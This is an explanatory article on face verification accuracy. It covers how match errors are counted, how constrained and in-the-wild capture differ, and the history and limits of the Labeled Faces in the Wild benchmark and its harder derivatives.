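# Face verification accuracy on in-the-wild photographs and under constrained capture

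## How face verification works and how its errors are counted

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use it to let their owners unlock them by face, and airport gates use it to compare travellers with the portraits on their passport chips. The software makes very few mistakes on posed portraits taken under fixed rules, and more on many kinds of photographs taken without them. The apparent size of that gap depends a good deal on how one counts the mistakes and which photographs one compares.

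According to Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, Bledsoe, Chan and Bisson attributed the difficulty of recognizing faces to head rotation, lighting, expression and ageing in 1966, when their system still needed a person to mark the landmarks on each face. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973, but for decades afterwards many systems worked only under fixed pose and lighting. Neural networks trained on very large photo collections became the dominant method in the 2010s and made that requirement less strict. Kim and colleagues write that a system must represent pictures of one person similarly despite differences in age and lighting, while also representing pictures of two people differently, even when the two are sisters.

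Much of the public evidence comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers send NIST their compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see.

### From photograph to decision

A system first runs a detector, which draws a box around each face in the picture and, in most current systems, also marks five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall on fixed spots in a small standard image. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) describes a crowd-monitoring system that uses crops of 112 by 112 pixels and rescales the colour values of each crop to the same average and spread. This alignment straightens a tilted head, but it can't do much for a head that has turned away, because the far cheek isn't in the picture.

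Sometimes the detector finds nothing, or the software refuses the image. No comparison takes place, and testers call this a failure to enrol.

Next, a neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers called the embedding, which NIST and the industry also call a "template" or "feature vector". Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of one person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of the technology, describes how the data shrinks at each step, from about 2 million pixel values in a surveillance scene to 12,544 pixels in the aligned face, 512 numbers in the embedding, and one number from the comparison.

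There is no standard embedding. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, found sizes from under 100 bytes to over 4 kilobytes and saw no prospect of agreement on a standard. Different networks also use different coordinate systems, so their embeddings must be aligned before they can be compared. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fits an alignment between two networks' embeddings using 70% of the people in a dataset, then tests comparisons on the remaining 30%.

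The software then compares two embeddings, x and y. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

If embeddings had only two numbers, two faces with embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and two with embeddings (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would score 0. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, with more terms in the sum.

In the last step, the system compares the similarity score with a threshold and declares a match if the score reaches it. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's testing, treats the threshold as a policy that the system's owner sets. Owners choose very different values. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a city surveillance system, sets the threshold at 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* sets it at 0.72, although both systems use a network from the ArcFace family and compute a cosine.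 A pair of images that scored 0.5 would therefore match in the first system but not in the second.

A score means little by itself. Grother, Ngan and Watson warn in *State of the Art in Biometrics* that scores are not probabilities or "percentage matches", and that every vendor picks its own scale. Grother gives the example of two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave the pair 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of strangers would score that high on the same algorithm. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the pair 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but was a failed match, because about 2 in 1,000 pairs of strangers would score at least that high on NEC's algorithm.

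Working products add two more components, both shown in Grother's diagram of the process. One checks for attacks, such as a printed photograph held up to the camera. The other checks the quality of the picture and can prompt a retake, which greatly affects the error rates.

### Verification and identification

In verification, a person makes a claim ("this is my passport"), and the software tests it with one comparison. In identification, there is no claim, so the software compares a photograph with every entry in a gallery and returns the best candidates, if any. Kim and colleagues divide identification into two kinds of search. In one, the person is certain to be in the gallery, and the software only has to rank the entries. In the other, the person may be absent, so the right answer may be an empty list.

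A threshold that lets through one pair of strangers in a million is strict for unlocking a phone, but in a gallery of 12 million people it would produce about 12 false matches per search. Grother and colleagues calculated that if only one search in 400 is to raise a false alarm in a gallery of that size, each comparison can go wrong only about once in 5 billion times. This assumes that the software makes 12 million separate comparisons per search, which not all software does. Police investigators often avoid the problem by setting the threshold to zero and having a person look through the top candidates. An error rate from one of these tasks therefore can't be used as the error rate for another.

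### Counting the errors

A verification test needs two kinds of pairs. A genuine pair consists of two images of one person, and an impostor pair of images of two people. The software scores every pair, the tester picks a threshold T, and two error rates follow. In the form that Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*, use:

- false non-match rate, FNMR(T) = share of genuine pairs that score below T
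- false match rate, FMR(T) = share of impostor pairs that score T or above

Many academic papers use "false accept rate" (FAR) for the FMR and report the true accept rate (TAR), which is 1 minus the FNMR. "TAR of 97% at a FAR of 1 in 10,000" and "FNMR of 3% at an FMR of 0.0001" are the same result. Biometrics specialists prefer to distinguish these terms. Grother and colleagues use FMR and FNMR for single comparisons of two templates, and "false accept" and "false reject" for whole transactions, in which a person may get several tries.

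NIST counts failures to enrol by treating any comparison with a failed template as if it had scored low, which raises the FNMR and lowers the FMR. Because some software fails without reporting an error, NIST also counts a template as a failure if it is smaller than 0.3 times the algorithm's median size. A tester who left out these comparisons would get a lower FNMR from the same software.

A small invented example shows how the two rates move. Ten genuine pairs score

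0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.55, 0.46, 0.31

and ten impostor pairs score

0.52, 0.43, 0.37, 0.30, 0.26, 0.21, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.02.

The two lists overlap, so no threshold gets everything right.

| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | Impostor pairs accepted | FNMR | TAR | FMR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.35 | 1 | 3 | 10% | 90% | 30% | 80% |
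| 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.54 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 75% |

As the threshold rises, the system accepts the same number of impostors or fewer, and it rejects the same number of genuine pairs or more. The system's owner chooses the threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, both error rates here are 10%, which testers call the equal error rate.

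The last column is verification accuracy, the share of correct decisions when a test has as many genuine pairs as impostor pairs. It equals 1 minus the average of FMR and FNMR. The thresholds 0.45 and 0.54 both give 90% accuracy, but their errors differ. At 0.45, one impostor in ten gets in and one genuine user in ten has to try again, while at 0.54 no impostors get in and two genuine users in ten have to try again. That difference would matter to both a bank and a photo-album app.

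To report an FNMR at a fixed FMR (the operating point), NIST sorts the impostor scores and sets the threshold at the score that only the chosen share of them reaches. It then counts the genuine pairs that score below the threshold. Apple, for example, claims an FMR of about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID, with a higher chance of a false match for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

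### Why 99.5% and "1% at one in a million" don't compare

Two systems can both score 99.5% on balanced pairs but accept very different numbers of impostors. If the FMR and FNMR are both 0.5%, the system accepts about 5,000 out of a million impostors. If the FNMR is 1% and the FMR is 1 in 1,000,000, it accepts about one. This is why Grother and colleagues advise anyone who hears that an algorithm is "99.5% accurate" to ask whether that is a true accept rate, and at what false accept rate. They also advise asking how likely an impostor is and what the consequences of each kind of mistake would be.

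A lower accuracy doesn't show that one set of photographs is harder than another if the tests used different thresholds. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press report from March 2026, gives one company's FNMR on border-crossing photographs as 0.0108 at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000. That is 1.08% of genuine pairs, and accuracy on balanced pairs at that threshold would be about 99.46%. A test on news photographs might report 99.8%, but at a threshold the tester chose to minimize the two errors combined. That threshold may let in two impostors in a thousand, which is 2,000 times the rate on the border test.

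One measure can be converted to the other only with the full list of scores, because the two depend on different parts of it. In the invented example, replacing the impostor pair that scored 0.02 with a pair of look-alikes who score 0.80 lowers the best possible accuracy from 90% to 85%. But the threshold that keeps every impostor out now has to be above 0.80, and the FNMR there rises from 20% to 70%. The result at a strict operating point depends on the few most similar strangers in the test, who have little effect on accuracy on balanced pairs.

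The number of impostor pairs in a test limits how low an FMR it can measure. If a tester sees no false matches in N independent impostor comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). The "0%" in the table comes from the ten impostor pairs above, so the true FMR could be nearly 30%. Labeled Faces in the Wild, the best-known test on news photographs, has 3,000 impostor pairs in its standard protocol. At an FMR of 0.01%, fewer than one of them would pass on average, which is why *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models that uses the test for comparison, reports its main results at an FMR of 1%. NIST gets around the limit by comparing everybody with everybody, which yields on the order of 10 billion impostor comparisons from about 100,000 visa photographs. These comparisons aren't independent, because each photograph appears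 in many of them, so Grother and colleagues put the lowest measurable FMR somewhat above 3/N.

*Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses a threshold of 0.72, chosen on a test of 200 pairs. In that test, 93% of the declared matches were right, and the system found 81% of the genuine pairs. If half of the 200 were impostor pairs, about 6% of those were wrongly accepted. The system uses the same threshold to search for missing people in a gallery of up to 50,000 faces. At a 6% error rate, each search of a full gallery would return about 3,000 wrong people. The real rate may well be lower if the test pairs were unusually hard, but 200 pairs are too few to tell.

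### What constrained capture controls

"Constrained" and "unconstrained" describe how a photograph was taken. Capture is constrained when rules fix the conditions and someone or something enforces them. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions in which recognition should work, and gives head-rotation limits of 8 degrees of roll (tilting toward a shoulder), 5 of yaw (turning left or right) and 5 of pitch (nodding up or down).

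Rules for light specify even illumination and correct exposure, and rules for the face specify a neutral expression, open eyes, and no sunglasses, mask or hat. Resolution matters most on the face, so testers tend to count the pixels between the eyes instead of measuring file size. Distance and camera also matter, since a cheap lens very close to a face distorts its proportions. An earlier talk, Grother (2021), sorts such factors into imaging variables (light, exposure, focus, resolution) and subject variables (head orientation, expression, sunglasses, movement). This distinction is useful because the remedies differ, since a better lamp fixes poor light but not a lowered head.

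Software can help enforce photo requirements. Yang (2023) describes NIST's test of programs that check portraits against an international quality standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, which covers items such as a uniform background, head size, cropping, pose, neutral expression and the absence of a head covering. According to NIST (2023), developers most often implemented checks for the number of faces in the picture, the three head angles, whether the eyes are open, and the distance between the eyes.

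Grother and colleagues contrast a capture device that checks for a face and assesses image quality with one that does neither. The device without checks never reports a failed capture, so its bad pictures show up later as false non-matches. The device with checks reports some failures but then has a lower false non-match rate (FNMR). An attendant does the same job by looking at the picture and retaking it. Error rates on constrained images are therefore low partly because a device or an attendant rejected bad pictures before the comparison.

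Rules at the camera can control the other factors, but not how much a face ages between two photographs. An authority can still limit that ageing by requiring a new picture periodically, as with passport renewal.

Capture is unconstrained when nobody set rules for how the photograph was taken, or when somebody took it for another purpose. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues introduced the *Labeled Faces in the Wild* test in 2007, and they wanted existing pictures whose composition they had not controlled. They contrasted these with pictures from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, an earlier US research programme whose image sets also included outdoor photographs in uncontrolled light. The experimenters in that programme had still planned one smiling and one neutral picture of each subject. Huang and colleagues call this controlled variation, in contrast to the natural variation in news pictures,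 where the same athlete may appear once in mid-game and once at a press conference.

### From the visa portrait to the surveillance frame

Most systems in use work in conditions somewhere between the studio and the street. The descriptions below draw mainly on Grother and colleagues' 2020 and 2021 accounts of NIST's image sets. Eye distances are averages.

| Kind of image | Who controls the shot | What usually varies | Size in pixels |
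|---|---|---|---|
| Visa portrait | A photographer who follows portrait rules | Very little in pose; some files are photographs of paper prints | 252 × 300, with 69 between the eyes |
| Mugshot | Police staff with a standard set-up | Slight turns of the head | Often 480 × 600, with 113 between the eyes |
| Border webcam | An officer who points the camera at a cooperating traveller, in a hurry | Head angle, strong light from behind, faces partly cut off | Mostly 320 × 240, with 38 between the eyes |
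| Unattended kiosk | Nobody | Heads bent down, sometimes by more than 45 degrees; tall people cut off above the eyes | 320 × 240 |
| News photograph | A photographer with other aims | Pose, light, expression, hair or hands over the face | Very wide range |
| Surveillance frame | Nobody, and the subject may not know of the camera | All of the above, plus distance and motion blur | The face may fill only a few dozen pixels each way |

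Border webcam and kiosk images have the same dimensions but are captured differently. At the border, an officer aims the camera. The kiosk's camera sits above a touch screen and takes its picture either without telling the traveller to look up or without waiting until the traveller does. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a vendor's summary of NIST's results, describes the kiosk's users as cooperating subjects, which is true in the sense that they are filling in the form on the screen. Grother and colleagues point out that nobody originally meant these pictures for face recognition. A test description that calls its subjects cooperative is therefore informative only if the reader considers what they were cooperating with.

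News photographs can't simply be ranked below kiosk pictures in quality, because a press photographer has a good camera and a reason to get the face in focus. But the photographer doesn't care whether the subject is looking straight ahead.

### Three meanings of "wild"

People use "in the wild" to describe how an image was taken, how good it is, or how it got into a test, and an image can fit one of these senses without fitting the others. NIST attaches a type to each image it gives an algorithm, and it labels border, kiosk and news pictures "wild". It gives profile mugshots the same label, even though their capture is controlled. Police take them in the same session and with the same standardised set-up as frontal mugshots, but with the head at 90 degrees.

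A photograph taken under constrained capture can be lower in quality than one taken in the wild. A visa portrait, for example, is taken under constrained conditions but loses quality when someone photographs a paper print of it. By contrast, Grother and colleagues tested algorithms on images from child-exploitation investigations, which they call arbitrarily unconstrained, with subjects in any position and with hands or hair across the face. Those images mostly come from modern cameras, are rarely out of focus, and average 70 pixels between the eyes, one more than the visa portraits. They are hard for algorithms because of pose, occlusion and the age of the subjects, and a sharper camera would help little.

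Selection works in two stages, and the first determines which pictures enter the collection. Huang and colleagues used photographs taken without constraints, but kept only faces that the automatic Viola-Jones detector had found. As they acknowledge, their collection therefore has few side views and few faces seen from above or below. They add that very dark or extreme lighting is also rare.

The second stage pairs the pictures, and the camera does not affect this step. In its 2020 tests, NIST formed impostor pairs among visa and news photographs without regard to sex or age, but it paired mugshots of different people only within the same sex. Strangers who share a sex, an age group and a country of birth look more alike than strangers picked at random, so pairing them raises the FMR at a given threshold. Grother shows how large this effect can be in a 2026-era chart for one algorithm at a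 single threshold. The chart covers only men aged 20 to 35 and uses good frontal portraits from immigration offices. The FMR was about 1 in 1,000,000 for a man born in Ghana and a man born in Poland, the lowest value on the chart. It was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for two men born in Ghana.

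## Labeled Faces in the Wild and what its score can show

For years, developers reported scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW, as evidence that their software could handle everyday photographs. Anyone could download the test after its release in 2007, and leading systems now get about 99.8% of its pairs right. How much that score shows depends on how the test's makers chose and paired the photographs.

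### How the collection came about

The photographs came from Faces in the Wild, a Berkeley project in which Tamara Berg, David Forsyth and colleagues gathered news pictures from the web and used software to match the faces to names in the captions. The software got about 77% of the names right, and the collection had many duplicates. Other researchers still kept making their own subsets of it, so Huang and colleagues decided to clean it up properly.

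They ran the Viola-Jones face detector on every picture. A person then removed detections that weren't faces and any face that nobody could name from the caption or general knowledge. Removing duplicates took a lot of work because the same photograph often appeared several times with different cropping or compression. The team kept both pictures if two photographers had caught a celebrity at nearly the same moment from slightly different angles. They enlarged the detector's box by a factor of 2.2 in each dimension to include the whole head, then scaled the result to 250 by 250 pixels.

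Labeled Faces in the Wild contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Only 1,680 have two or more images. The other 4,069 have one each, so they can appear in impostor pairs but never in genuine ones.

Huang and colleagues used photographs that weren't taken for face recognition because anyone building a laboratory collection has to decide how many subjects should have beards or wear sunglasses, and how many backgrounds should contain cars or basketball courts. There is no obvious way to pick those numbers, and news photographs already contain a mixture. In a 2016 survey of work on LFW, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues add that a method that works on five fixed head poses may fail on arbitrary ones, and that a method for handling poor light may not combine well with one for covered faces. By 2006, results on some of the controlled collections had nearly stopped improving, while systems still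 did badly on real-world pictures.

News photographs have their own biases, including a shortage of side views and extreme lighting, which LFW's makers acknowledged. According to the survey, most of the faces are within 20 degrees of frontal. Grother's limit for good portraits is 5 degrees of left or right turn, so LFW is much less constrained than a visa portrait, but it leaves out many of the conditions in which a camera can capture a face. LFW also excludes every face its detector missed, so it provides little evidence about failures to enrol.

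### The ten-fold protocol

The test has two parts. View 1, for development, has 2,200 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs, and researchers may use it as often as they like. View 2, for the published score, has 6,000 pairs in ten groups, or folds, each with 300 genuine and 300 impostor pairs.

To make a genuine pair, the makers picked a random person with at least two pictures, then two of that person's pictures. To make an impostor pair, they picked two random people and one picture of each. Choosing people first kept George W. Bush, who has the most pictures in LFW, from dominating the genuine pairs. But two people picked at random often differ in sex, age or hair, which makes many of the pairs easy, according to the survey. The average age difference is 4.94 years in the genuine pairs and 14.85 years in the impostor pairs, according to *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*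 (2026), so a program that could only estimate ages would do better than chance.

Each person belongs to only one fold. For each of ten runs, the tester sets the threshold on nine folds, usually where it gives the fewest mistakes, and then scores the 600 pairs in the remaining fold. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the ten accuracies, the published score is their mean, and its standard error is

SE = σ / √10, where σ² = Σ(pᵢ − mean)² / 9.

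Early methods used the nine folds both to learn what faces look like and to set the threshold. Modern networks learn this from other collections, so the nine folds often serve only to set the threshold.

A pair counts as wrong if the system gives no answer for it. Kumar and colleagues reported 85.29% accuracy in 2009, but their software had failed on 53 pairs, and they had counted about 85% of those as correct. The survey's corrected score, which counts all 53 as wrong, is 84.52%.

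Unlike NIST's photographs, the LFW test pairs are public. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2007 that a hidden test set would be better, but that they were publishing theirs for practical reasons. They asked researchers to use View 2 only once if possible, because picking the best of several systems on it raises the score. By 2016 more than 50 papers had reported improvements on LFW. Because researchers have worked on the same 6,000 pairs for so long, their scores are probably somewhat too high, even if each team followed the rules.

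The makers later sorted results into six categories by the training data allowed. The highest scores come from the most permissive category, which lets developers train on any number of labelled faces from elsewhere as long as none of the people appear in the test. Developers may not always keep to that condition.

### From 60% to 99.8%

Guessing would score 50% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. In 2008, Huang and colleagues tested Eigenfaces, a classic method that describes each face as a mixture of standard patterns and measures the distance between descriptions. It scored 60.02%. The best method they found, by Nowak and Jurie, scored 72.45% on the original images and 73.33% on aligned faces, with overlapping standard errors.

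Progress over the next few years came from better descriptions of small patches of the face, better alignment and more training data. *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition* (2011) describes a system from the company face.com that scored 91.3%. The system used a three-dimensional model of the head to turn each face to the front. By 2013 the best score in the survey was 96.33%.

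Neural networks then became the leading method. *DeepFace* (2014), a paper from Facebook, describes a network with more than 120 million parameters, trained on four million pictures of more than 4,000 people. The network scored 97.35%, making over 27% fewer errors than the previous best system. A year later, Google's FaceNet reached 99.63% after training on at least 200 million pictures. Its developers used triplets of pictures, two of one person and one of somebody else, to train it to place the matching pair closer together than the mismatched pairs by a set margin.

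| Year | System | Accuracy | Errors in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Eigenfaces | 60.02% | 2,399 |
| 2008 | Nowak and Jurie, aligned faces | 73.33% | 1,600 |
| 2009 | Kumar and colleagues, corrected | 84.52% | 929 |
| 2011 | face.com | 91.30% | 522 |
| 2013 | Best in the survey before DeepFace | 96.33% | 220 |
| 2014 | DeepFace | 97.35% | 159 |
| 2014 | DeepID2 | 99.15% | 51 |
| 2015 | FaceNet | 99.63% | 22 |
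| 2017 | L2-Softmax | 99.78% | 13 |
| 2026 | AdaFace, ordinary cosine comparison | 99.78% | 13 |
| 2026 | AdaFace, best DenseFace variant | 99.83% | 10 |

The last two rows come from *DenseFace* (2026), which proposes a new way of comparing embeddings to reduce bias between groups. Its baseline network gets the same score as the leading system of 2017. Face recognition improved a good deal in those nine years, but LFW scores were already so close to perfect that they could barely show it. *Position* now treats LFW as the easiest setting for face verification, reasoning that a model that fails there will certainly fail on harder tests.

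The test could still separate methods when scores were lower. *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017) compares two networks and two training sets using the same training method. A shallow network trained on the smaller set scored 98.00%, a deeper one scored 99.18%, and the deeper one with about ten times as many training pictures scored 99.63%. The number of errors fell from 120 to 49 to 22, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

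How the pictures are prepared can matter more than which network is used. FaceNet made about 68 errors when its developers cropped the middle of each picture, and 22 when they aligned the faces with their own face detector. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that an older set of embeddings from ArcFace, a widely used network family, scored 81.68%, while embeddings regenerated with proper alignment scored 98.80%. A low LFW score may therefore be due only to badly cropped faces.

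### How well people do

Kumar and colleagues also tested people on LFW, and the results became a target for software developers. People scored 99.2% on the full pictures, 97.53% on a tight crop of the face, and 94.27% when the researchers hid the face and left the hair, body and background.

Papers from 2014 that described their systems as close to human level or beyond it were using the human score of 97.53% on cropped faces. DeepFace fell just short of that score, and GaussianFace passed it with 98.52%. FaceNet also beat the higher human score on full pictures. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either people or software. Many of the people in LFW are celebrities whom the human judges had seen before, an advantage the rules forbid for software. But the judges in the 97.53% test couldn't see the hair and surroundings that they would see in ordinary life.

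I see nothing in the rules that would prevent a score of 94.27% without a visible face, given how the makers formed the pairs.

Hair and build are often enough to tell two random strangers apart, and two news pictures of the same athlete may both show a tennis court. Recognizing a celebrity's hair would also help. The best software of 2012 scored 93.30% with the face in view, slightly worse than people who couldn't see the face. A high score on these pairs therefore takes less skill at comparing faces than one might think. Most of today's systems crop out the background, so this doesn't mean that they rely on it.

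### What 12 errors can tell

An accuracy of 99.8% is 12 errors in 6,000 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.998 × 0.002 / 6,000) ≈ 0.00058,

or 0.058 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.11 points either way. The system's long-run accuracy on pairs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 99.69% to 99.91%. The real margin is probably a little wider, because the 12,000 places in the 6,000 pairs hold only about 7,700 different images, so some pictures appear in several pairs.

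The ordinary DenseFace baseline scored 99.78% and the best variant scored 99.83%, a difference of three pairs. In the 2017 results, a combination of ten networks from Baidu scored 99.77% and L2-Softmax scored 99.78%, a difference of one pair.

Two systems tested on the same pairs can be compared more precisely, but only with a list of each system's errors. Suppose one system makes 22 errors and another makes 12. Each system's accuracy is the same whether or not their errors overlap, but the strength of the evidence that one is better depends on the overlap. If the 12 errors are all among the 22, the second system is better on ten pairs and worse on none, which would happen by chance only about once in 500. If the lists have no pair in common, the second system is better on 22 pairs and worse on 12, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

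If all 12 errors were false matches, the false match rate (FMR) would be 0.4%. Even if a system accepted none of the 3,000 impostor pairs, we could only conclude, by the rule of three, that its FMR is probably below 1 in 1,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000,000 in the same way would require about three million independent impostor pairs with no false matches.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in the dataset. The Labeled Faces in the Wild home page lists seven pairs in View 2 that are wrongly labeled as genuine, although its text still counts six. For instance, one picture filed under the skier Janica Kostelic shows her rival Anja Paerson. Two of the seven pairs are mislabeled because two basketball coaches are both named Jim O'Brien. The face.com system exposed that mistake in 2011, when it clearly distinguished the two men.

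The makers have left the labelling errors in place, and ask others to do the same, so that new scores can be compared with old ones. A system that judged every pair correctly would be marked wrong on seven and score 99.88%. All seven are labelled as genuine pairs, so they raise the false non-match rate (FNMR) but do not affect the false match rate (FMR). Mislabelled pictures in impostor pairs generally don't affect the score, because the two pictures still show different people.

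A system that scores 99.8% has 12 errors, and up to seven of them could be the mislabeled pairs. If all seven are, the system made only five real mistakes, and by the same count the best DenseFace variant made three. Published scores don't show how many of the errors are mislabeled pairs. The survey did examine FaceNet's 22 errors individually, and found that five were mistakes in the answer key. One of the other 17 was a pair of pictures of Nicole Kidman, in one of which she wore the artificial nose she had as Virginia Woolf in *The Hours*. The survey questions whether anyone should train a system until it gets that pair right. It also warns that a system scoring above the ceiling has probably been fitted to the test in some way, since it would have to repeat the answer key's mistakes.

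### The same photographs at a stricter threshold

In *A benchmark study of large-scale unconstrained face recognition* (2014), Shengcai Liao and three colleagues argued that the standard protocol made software look better than it was. A system with 97% accuracy, they noted, may still accept 3% of impostors. Their protocol, BLUFR, kept the LFW photographs but replaced the 6,000 pairs with a far larger set. According to Liao's *Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition*, each of its ten trials has on average about 157,000 genuine and 47 million impostor comparisons. Comparing 9,700 images with one another in every possible way gives roughly that many.

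The extra impostor pairs make a low FMR measurable. At an FMR of 0.1%, BLUFR has about 47,000 impostor pairs above the threshold. The standard test has three, so a single unusual pair can move its result.

Liao and colleagues tried 21 combinations of image features and learning methods. The best accepted only 41.66% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1%, and they concluded that the problem was "still largely unresolved". This result is not directly comparable with the 97% headline score, because different systems produced the two figures. *Face Search at Scale* (2015) offers a cleaner comparison because it tested one commercial product under both protocols. The product scored 90.35% on the standard test and had a true accept rate (TAR) of 58.56% under BLUFR.

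Later systems did much better. The table combines that earlier result with the scores collected in *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning*, whose own system is in the last row.

| System | Standard accuracy | TAR at 0.1% FMR under BLUFR | FNMR under BLUFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | 90.35% | 58.56% | 41.44% |
| CASIA | 97.73% | 80.26% | 19.74% |
| FSS | 98.20% | 89.80% | 10.20% |
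| NormFace | 99.19% | 95.83% | 4.17% |
| Center Loss | 99.28% | 92.97% | 7.03% |
| DeepVisage | 99.62% | 98.65% | 1.35% |
| vMF-FL | 99.63% | 99.10% | 0.90% |

From CASIA to vMF-FL, accuracy rises by less than two points and the TAR by almost 19. Center Loss is more accurate than NormFace but rejects far more genuine pairs at the strict threshold. DeepVisage and vMF-FL differ by one pair on the standard test, but vMF-FL rejects a third fewer genuine pairs under BLUFR.

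Most of the drop from one column to the next presumably comes from the stricter threshold. Worse light or more awkward poses can't explain it, since both protocols use the same photographs. The commercial product's two error rates averaged 9.65% on the standard test, so requiring an FMR of 0.1% was bound to make it reject many genuine pairs.

The choice of pairs may contribute too. *DeepVisage* (2017) reports a TAR of 99.7% at an FMR of 0.1% on the standard 6,000 pairs, compared with the 98.65% under BLUFR. The FNMR is more than four times as high on the larger set, for the same system and nominal FMR. Part of that difference could be noise, because three impostor pairs set the threshold in the smaller test. The two sets also weight people differently. When a tester compares every picture with every other, someone with 100 pictures contributes 4,950 genuine pairs and someone with two contributes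 one, whereas the standard protocol gives both people the same chance of being picked. A TAR on LFW is hard to interpret unless the paper states which set of pairs it used, and the DeepVisage team left some published results out of their comparison because they couldn't tell which set was used.

At BLUFR's FMR of 0.1%, a system still accepts one impostor in a thousand, which is 1,000 times the rate at which NIST reports results on border photographs. By 2017 the leading system also scored above 99% on this harder version, so it too left little room to measure further improvement.

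### The makers' warning

Companies as well as academics used LFW. In 2014 and 2015 its creators added commercial results from VisionLabs, Face++, Baidu and others to their results page, and a buyer could easily have taken a 99% score there as a sign that a product was ready for use.

The survey already contained evidence against that reading. Megvii, the company behind Face++, scored 99.50% on LFW but found that its system did less well in a real-world security check. The survey also gives the example of an office building with 901 people in its gallery. A verification system with 99% accuracy would, on average, match each photograph to nine wrong people as well as the right one, and would then have to choose among ten faces resembling the person at the door.

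LFW's makers now warn on its home page that they published it to help researchers, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". The collection has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and many ethnic groups have little or no representation. The makers do not consider the numbers large enough for strong conclusions even about the groups that do appear. They add that poor lighting, extreme pose, strong occlusion and low resolution are not a major part of the test, although these conditions matter most for software meant to work "in the wild".

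## Test sets derived from LFW for pose, age and image quality

By 2016 the best systems made only a couple of dozen errors on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and researchers began to build harder tests in the same format. Most of the new sets follow LFW's ten-fold protocol, with 6,000 pairs of their own. For the genuine pairs, which show the same person twice, researchers chose photographs that differ a lot in one respect, such as head pose or age. Several sets also replace LFW's randomly paired strangers with strangers who look more alike.

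Because these sets kept LFW's format, a laboratory with code for LFW could adopt them by swapping only the pictures and the list of pairs. If a set also keeps LFW's people, developers can use it with any training collection that leaves out everyone in LFW.

### Age

In *Cross-Age LFW*, Zheng, Deng and Hu (2017) measured how much LFW's choice of pairs helps software by testing a rule that doesn't compare faces. The rule labels two pictures an impostor pair if the people differ in sex or race, or if their estimated ages are more than 10 years apart. It got 86.23% of LFW's pairs right, more than Kumar and colleagues' 2009 face recognition system.

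To build CALFW, Zheng and colleagues had 300 student volunteers search the web for more pictures of the people in LFW, adding words such as "young", "old" and "childhood" to the names. The team removed duplicates and checked the names against LFW's pictures and the source web pages. Three judges voted on doubtful cases. Each genuine pair used the two pictures of a person with the largest age gap, and each impostor pair randomly matched two people of the same sex and race. The average age gap in genuine pairs rose from 4.9 years in LFW to 16.6 in CALFW, close to the 16.1 years in CALFW's impostor pairs. On the CALFW pairs, the rule that ignores faces scored 51.80%, barely better than guessing.

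The 16.6-year figure is rough because the ages are estimates from DEX, a program that predicts age from a face. Moschoglou, Papaioannou and colleagues (2017, *AgeDB*) ran DEX on pictures of people whose ages were known and found an average error of 13.1 years.

AgeDB includes only pictures whose captions revealed the person's exact age, for instance by giving the year. It has 16,488 images of 568 famous people. Four tests in LFW's format use an earlier version of the collection, with age gaps of 5, 10, 20 and 30 years. Impostor pairs have the same age gap as genuine pairs, so the gap can't be used to tell them apart. A network trained with Center Loss scored 95.9% at 5 years and 90.7% at 30, while one trained with Marginal Loss scored 98.1% and 95.7%. Both made more than twice as many errors at 30 years as at 5. This is better evidence that ageing causes errors than a comparison of CALFW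 with LFW, because the four tests come from one collection. Later papers mostly use the 30-year test, AgeDB-30.

### Pose

LFW has so few side views that *A Comprehensive Survey on Pose-Invariant Face Recognition* (2015) classes it as a test of near-frontal recognition.

Sengupta et al., in *Frontal to Profile Face Verification in the Wild*, collected front and side views of celebrities. The test known as CFP-FP pairs a front view with a side view. People did almost as well on these pairs (94.57%) as on pairs of front views (96.24%). A deep network that was about as good as people on the front views scored only 84.91% on the mixed pairs.

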